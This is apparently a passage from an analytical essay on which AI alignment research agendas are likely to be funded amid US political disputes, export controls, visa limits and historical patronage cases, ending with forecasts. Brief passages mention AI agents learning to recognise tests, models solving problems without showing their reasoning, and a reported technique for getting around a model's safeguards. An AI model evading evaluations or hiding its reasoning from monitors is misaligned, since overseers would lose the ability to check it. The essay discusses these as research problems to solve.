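The government was also inconsistent in treating Anthropic's models as dangerous. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in April 2026. In May, according to Platformer, one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was trying to give agencies more access to them. This inconsistency makes the security argument harder to believe, although an agency can accept a risky tool if it needs it badly enough.

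Courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Both courts could be right about the facts, because officials can have a real security concern and still act on it out of anger at what a company has said.

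A test applied to a company affects everyone who works there, whatever their own views. Anthropic employs many alignment researchers, but the Pentagon does not pay for their work, and the company still went public at a high price two months after it lost in the appeals court. The designation has therefore not left the research short of money. The clearest harm to an individual researcher so far has been to Burns, who had already left the company.

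### Citizenship and clearances

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In response, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

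Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to access to them. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it odd that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to exclude foreigners of every nationality.

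The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). While it was in force, a British researcher on a work visa working on Fable's safety could not lawfully have used the model, but an American colleague with the same views could have. A White House official told Axios that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Even if that's true, the order shows how quickly the government can make citizenship a condition of doing alignment research at a private company.

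In early 2026, supervisors at NIST, the testing center's parent agency, also began telling foreign researchers that they could stay for only three years, including time already served. Reviews were to start with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and end with those from close allies such as Canada and Britain, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). In late February, managers said that nothing was final. NIST told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that it wanted to reduce risks to the country. Most of the scientists in these accounts work on physics and measurement, so it is unclear how much the limits affect AI testing.

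Under a broader rule, the government has since September 15, 2026 admitted foreign students for at most four years at a time, and those who need longer must apply for an extension or a new visa. According to AIP, more than 95 percent of noncitizen doctoral students in physics and astronomy take longer than four years. Doctorates in computer science often take as long. AIP (2026) reported that unions, universities and other groups sued in August to block the rule.

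Security clearances matter most for government evaluations. As these become classified, researchers without a clearance cannot take part or read the results. They can still do open research, as Frank Rosenblatt did, because the companies, universities and nonprofits that do most alignment work generally do not require one.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Cruz will no longer chair the Senate committee that published his list. House Democrats who wrote to NIST in February about its limits on foreign researchers had received no answer by their deadline, but they will soon be able to demand one.

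The testing center could gain the most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making it a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk, so the idea would have some support in both parties if Democrats took it up. Congress could also raise the center's budget and require it to publish. Any such law would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

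### Britain and China

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or the spread of disinformation. The United States renamed its own institute later. In both countries, researchers on those subjects lost a source of government support, while the study of dangerous capabilities continued.

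The British institute has since done much better than the American one. Its budget is about eight times as large, it helped test Fable's safeguards in 2026, and it still publishes. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. This is alignment research, and the British government paid for it after dropping "safety" from the institute's name. The renaming alone therefore cannot explain the American center's troubles. Its small budget and lack of a permanent leader seem more important.

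In China the state decides what counts as a safe model. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Aligning a model therefore includes making it avoid politically forbidden answers. A company can train a model to refuse questions about a banned protest in much the same way that companies elsewhere train models to refuse questions about making a bomb. This gives Chinese companies a strong reason to fund some kinds of alignment research, though not research that would help a model answer political questions honestly. The rules exempt organizations that develop models without offering them to the public, so a university laboratory has more freedom than a company.

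China also promotes its own approach abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in China. The same month, NSF announced plans to stop researchers from spending its grants on joint work with Chinese companies and universities that the Pentagon and other agencies consider security risks. Under those plans, an American alignment researcher would need other funding to work with one of those universities.

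## Which alignment agendas does the record suggest will be funded?

Funders are most likely to pay for alignment research that helps someone operate, sell or defend an AI system. Judging by the earlier cases, interpretability, robustness, evaluations and the oversight of deployed systems are more likely to be funded than the mathematical theory of agents, the welfare of AI systems, fairness, or research supporting a pause in AI development. Spending in 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this pattern, except that Coefficient Giving gave its largest-ever AI safety grant to a group that emphasizes theory.

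The table lists the main cases up to 2012 and shows whether each patron was judging the person, the idea or the work's use.

| Case | Patron | Test | The person | The program | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's cybernetics, from 1947 | US military offices | Person, though Wiener refused them first | Kept his chair, left computing | Kept military money under other names, broke up in the 1960s | Universities hire by discipline |
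| Qian Xuesen, 1950 | US military | Person | Lost his clearance, left for China | Continued without him | None for his removal |
| Soviet cybernetics, 1950–1955 | Soviet state | Idea | Computer specialists kept working | Continued in other words, then became official | Military need explains the recovery |
| Kitov's network, 1959 | Soviet army | Use | Lost his post and party membership | Nobody built it | Ministries guarded their information |
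| Kronrod's chess program, 1968 | Soviet physics institute | Person | Lost his job, left the field | Moved to another institute and won a world title | Physicists wanted the computer time |
| Lerner's control theory, 1971 | Soviet Academy | Person | Lost his posts, emigrated in 1988 | Colleagues continued it | None for his dismissal |
| Mel'čuk and machine translation, 1976 | Soviet institutes | Person | Lost his post, moved to Canada | His theory continued, but a translation laboratory closed | The laboratory did no teaching |
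| Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1960s | ONR | Use | Kept working with less money | Faded by about 1970 | Nobody could train several layers |
| Illinois laboratory, 1969–1974 | US Air Force | Use | Von Foerster retired | Closed | Two supportive officials left |
| Symbolic AI, 1962–1977 | ARPA | Use | Leaders kept their posts | Kept its money | Officials knew the researchers |
| Neural networks, 1970–2012 | Agencies, foundations and companies | Mostly use | Hinton moved to Canada by choice | Survived, then succeeded | Better chips and more data |

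### What the cases support

Five patterns appear in these cases, though none has more than four cases behind it.

- A program usually outlived the loss of its leader if colleagues could carry it on. Four cases support this: Qian, Kronrod, Lerner and Mel'čuk's theory of language. Machine translation did worse because the authorities removed whole groups of people.
- A use that a powerful patron cared about protected work from political trouble. Three cases support this: Soviet computing, American rocket guidance and symbolic AI. The Moscow translation laboratory is a counterexample, since it had paying customers and closed anyway.
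- Work was vulnerable if its patron could not name a use for it. The perceptron and the Illinois laboratory support this.
- A new description could save old research. Soviet computer specialists changed their vocabulary, and SRI's robotics group found military purposes for its work. The Illinois laboratory also tried to sound more practical, and failed.
- Several kinds of patron could carry a field through lean years. Only neural networks clearly support this. The Illinois laboratory, which relied mostly on the Air Force, is the obvious contrast.

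### Eight agendas and their likely patrons

Among today's alignment agendas, robustness research is about keeping a system working properly when someone attacks or tricks it. Oversight of deployed systems means monitoring AI agents at work and limiting what they can do. The mathematical theory of agents covers what it means for a system of any design to have goals and to reason about itself.

| Agenda | Patrons with a use for it | Political associations | More than one kind of patron? |
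|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | AI companies, the Pentagon, donors | Few | Yes |
| Robustness | AI companies, security agencies, donors | National security | Yes |
| Evaluations | AI companies, governments, donors | Regulation | Yes |
| Oversight of deployed systems | AI companies, security agencies, donors | Few so far | Yes |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Donors, especially Jaan Tallinn | The rationalist community | Barely |
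| Welfare of AI systems | A few donors, Anthropic | Conscious machines, animal welfare | Barely |
| Fairness | Companies, some donors | The left, diversity programs | Yes, but fewer since 2025 |
| Research supporting a pause | Tallinn and a few other donors | Opposition to the AI industry | Barely |

On this basis, the agendas in the top half of the table will probably attract far more money than those in the bottom half and lose less of it when the government changes.

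### The Pentagon's interest in interpretability and robustness

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits this expectation. The administration that issued it had just taken "safety" out of the testing center's name, yet the plan recommended fundamental research on interpretability, control and robustness. According to an excerpt in Insurance Journal (2025), the plan recommended this research because engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". Breaking Defense reported that the plan also asked the Pentagon and other agencies to coordinate on hackathons open to outsiders.

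DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) worked with the testing center to turn the recommendation into a program called AI Forge. In January 2026 they met with eight leading AI companies and with AI officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The resulting document, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them would not pay off quickly.

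DARPA wants researchers to find out which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision. Many current methods show only that an internal feature is correlated with the decision, which is little help in predicting what the model will do under stress. DARPA also wants research on sandboxes, enclosed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. Approving every action in advance would make the agent too slow, so researchers might require approval only for high-stakes actions and check the others afterward. Another problem is designing evaluations that still work when an agent has learned to recognize a test.

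Much of this is alignment research under another name. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that "follows human intent" and stays under human oversight. American officials may have chosen different words to avoid a political label, or because they were thinking about weapons and intelligence work. Either way, someone with a good idea for detecting misaligned goals could apply to both governments.

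AI Forge has so far attracted many universities but funded few, if any, projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. The program's online forum listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, although GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first application cycle had closed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, says the program plans to offer from $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. That may be too short for interpretability research, since DARPA's 28-month neural network program ended two decades before the technology was ready.

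Researchers who refuse military money can apply to other funders. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited proposals on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI. It offered up to $5 million or more over one to three years (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*).

### Evaluations and oversight

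Evaluations already received the most private grant money in 2024. Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants, reports that 68 percent of $28 million for technical AI safety went to evaluations and benchmarks. The $28 million was only part of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year.

In 2026 the grants became much larger. Coefficient Giving announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and is expanding its work on benchmarks. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years to expand its work on AI control.

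AI companies also pay outsiders to run evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a fund whose grants include tests of whether AI agents could help with cyberattacks or other large-scale harm, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports similar work on a smaller scale. In 2025 it recommended $548,000 for METR, an independent evaluator, though $428,000 depended on matching donations.

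Oversight is gaining political support too. According to Hashim and Irwin, a new body in Washington, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October 2026 and commissioned a report on risks including loss of control of models. It also told the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up ways to report AI incidents.

### Theory did better than expected

Coefficient Giving's record grant was $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving to do rigorous alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is certain and the rest depends on its hiring and computing needs. It argues that AI systems can now help make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check whether they are right than researchers who try to raise a test score.

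Coefficient also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, start an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

Britain's Alignment Project also funded theory. Its first round gave about £27 million to 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI, including what a system should remember or forget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia among the funders, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several donors. This is a broader group of funders than neural network research had for most of the years when its funding was scarce.

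Someone relying on the historical cases would have underestimated all this. AI that can help with proofs probably explains part of it, by making theory faster and cheaper. Coefficient's decision process may also matter. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it, which resembles ARPA's computing office in the 1960s. Such an office can back a long-term project that a review panel would reject, but it can also overlook people it does not know. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research instead of applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving's new call for people to found AI safety organizations, may somewhat widen the range of people it funds.

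Resolution is also starting with a single funder, the weakness that hurt the Illinois laboratory. It hopes to raise money elsewhere once it has results.

The mathematical theory of agents is a narrower subject, and its funding is closer to what the cases suggest. In 2025 SFF recommended about $1.7 million for six people or groups who work on it, including $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The total was about 5 percent of SFF's round and equal to about 1 percent of Resolution's grant.

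### Welfare, fairness and a pause

Research on the welfare of AI systems has survived on money from a few private funders, and it depends heavily on a few people's judgment. Good Ventures, for example, withdrew in 2024 and returned in 2025. Eleos AI, which specializes in this research, has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, according to *Regranting in 2026*. It also carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of an advanced model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so at least one company had a use for the work. Governments have no obvious use for it, and it may become more controversial. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) links to an article on a Google DeepMind paper that warns of a coming fight over AI welfare.

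Fairness research lost government support in the United States and Britain, and SFF has replaced little of it. In 2025, SFF's fairness reviewers recommended less than the $2–4 million SFF had planned. Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell received $170,000, all on the fairness reviewers' recommendation. Companies still have legal and commercial reasons to check their products for discrimination, so fairness research is unlikely to disappear, but more of it may move into companies, where outsiders can't see the results.

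Jaan Tallinn is a committed funder of research supporting a pause, and his priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. Other donors are interested in how countries could check that everyone is keeping an agreement. Astralis Foundation suggests that countries other than the United States and China could act as neutral verifiers. Governments might pay for some of the same techniques for other purposes, such as tracing restricted computer chips. AI companies have much less reason to pay for research that could halt their main business.

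The politics of a pause are less one-sided than those of fairness. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI. The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, so signing it doesn't amount to supporting a pause, but a politician of either party could find allies among the signatories.

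### Describing the same research to new patrons

AE Studio, which surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, now tells officials that alignment is "a national asset". It argues that an unpredictable model is a liability in defense or critical infrastructure, so the country with better-aligned AI will have AI it can trust. Its staff have published "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe" in The Wall Street Journal and "Trump's war on 'woke AI' is just Step 1" in the New York Post. They have also written about Judaism and AI in the Jewish newspaper The Forward, so they are not adapting the case only to conservatives.

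The company's work has also been rated "awardable" on three government marketplaces, run by the Pentagon's AI office, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm. The rating makes it easier for an agency to buy the work, but it isn't a contract. AE Studio still describes its alignment team as grant-funded, so there is little evidence yet that the new description has brought in much government money.

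The case for this approach is that the description can be accurate. Armed forces need AI that follows orders and does not leak secrets, and many officials would never read a proposal about the long-term future of humanity. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* says that bringing the government into conversation with universities and companies is a crucial step toward getting alignment research used in government and military systems. In the 1970s, SRI's robotics group kept working on planning and language by applying them to equipment repair, and this did not make the research worse.

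However, describing alignment work in a funder's political terms can gradually change the work. A researcher who promises reliable military agents may end up studying whether a model obeys its operator and neglect whether the operator should give the order. Talk of beating China may also encourage the race that many alignment researchers fear. Praise for one president's campaign against "woke AI" could be awkward under the next. These dangers seem real but manageable for a group with several funders, and they are more serious for a university laboratory that depends on one military grant.

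Funders also rename research fields. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 297 projects that use "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", and NSF's *Super Intelligence* page presents the agency as a major funder of "SI research". Applicants would have called much of this work AI a year earlier. Soviet geneticists similarly called their subject "biological cybernetics" to make it politically acceptable. Applicants who adopt the new term can presumably drop it when the government does.

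### Reasons to doubt these expectations

AI companies now pay for much of the alignment research. None of the historical patrons in the table made most of its money from a product whose dangers the researchers were studying, so the historical cases offer little guidance on when a company will drop a project. It can do so because the project won't improve the product or because the results might be embarrassing, and outsiders may never hear about it.

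Companies' funding of outside research is easier to see, and some of it goes to work with no immediate commercial use. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI improves. That is a good reason to fund complexity theory and economics. But the contribution is small for OpenAI, and it reveals little about what the company lets its own staff study.

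The donors all depend on AI companies, so having several of them is also less reassuring for an agenda. Stan says outside scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation alone may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. If AI valuations crashed, government money would matter more, which is another advantage for interpretability and robustness.

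Eleven cases are also very few, and historians remember most of them because someone famous was involved. A pattern based on three or four cases could easily be a coincidence. The earlier patrons generally didn't think they had only a few years to solve the problem. Coefficient Giving thinks this is possible and gives it as a reason for making larger and faster grants, so it may take risks that ONR would not have.

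Political and official plans can change within one election cycle. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could revive work the administration has cut. Britain's institute first said applications for a second Alignment Project round would open in the summer of 2026, then said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. Multiyear grants such as Redwood's give some protection from sudden changes, but AI Forge's one-year projects give very little.

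### Forecasts

The chances below are rough judgments. Each forecast is that an event will or will not happen by a deadline, and it fails if the opposite turns out to be true.

| Forecast | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge will have announced at least five funded projects, with at least one each on interpretability, control and robustness | December 31, 2027 | 75% |
| Congress will have given the US testing center at least $20 million for a single year, twice its current budget | December 31, 2027 | 50% |
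| Resolution will have announced at least $10 million from patrons other than Coefficient Giving | December 31, 2027 | 55% |
| The British government will have opened another call worth at least £10 million for alignment research | December 31, 2027 | 60% |
| SFF will not have recommended more than $5 million in its 2027 round for the six agent theorists and groups it supported in 2025 | December 31, 2027 | 85% |
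| No US federal agency will have opened a funding call mainly about the welfare of AI systems | December 31, 2028 | 95% |
| NSF will not have opened a call for AI research with "fairness" in its title | January 20, 2029 | 85% |
| No US federal agency will have opened a research call whose stated aims include verifying a pause in AI development | December 31, 2027 | 90% |

The AI Forge forecast is the best test of whether having a military use still protects research funding. The program already has a sponsor, a list of problems and many interested universities, so if it funds fewer than five projects, a lack of good applicants is unlikely to be the reason.

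The forecast about Resolution is much less certain. The Associated Press reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, which leaves them less time to give before the deadline. Other donors may also see little need to fund a group that already has $160 million.
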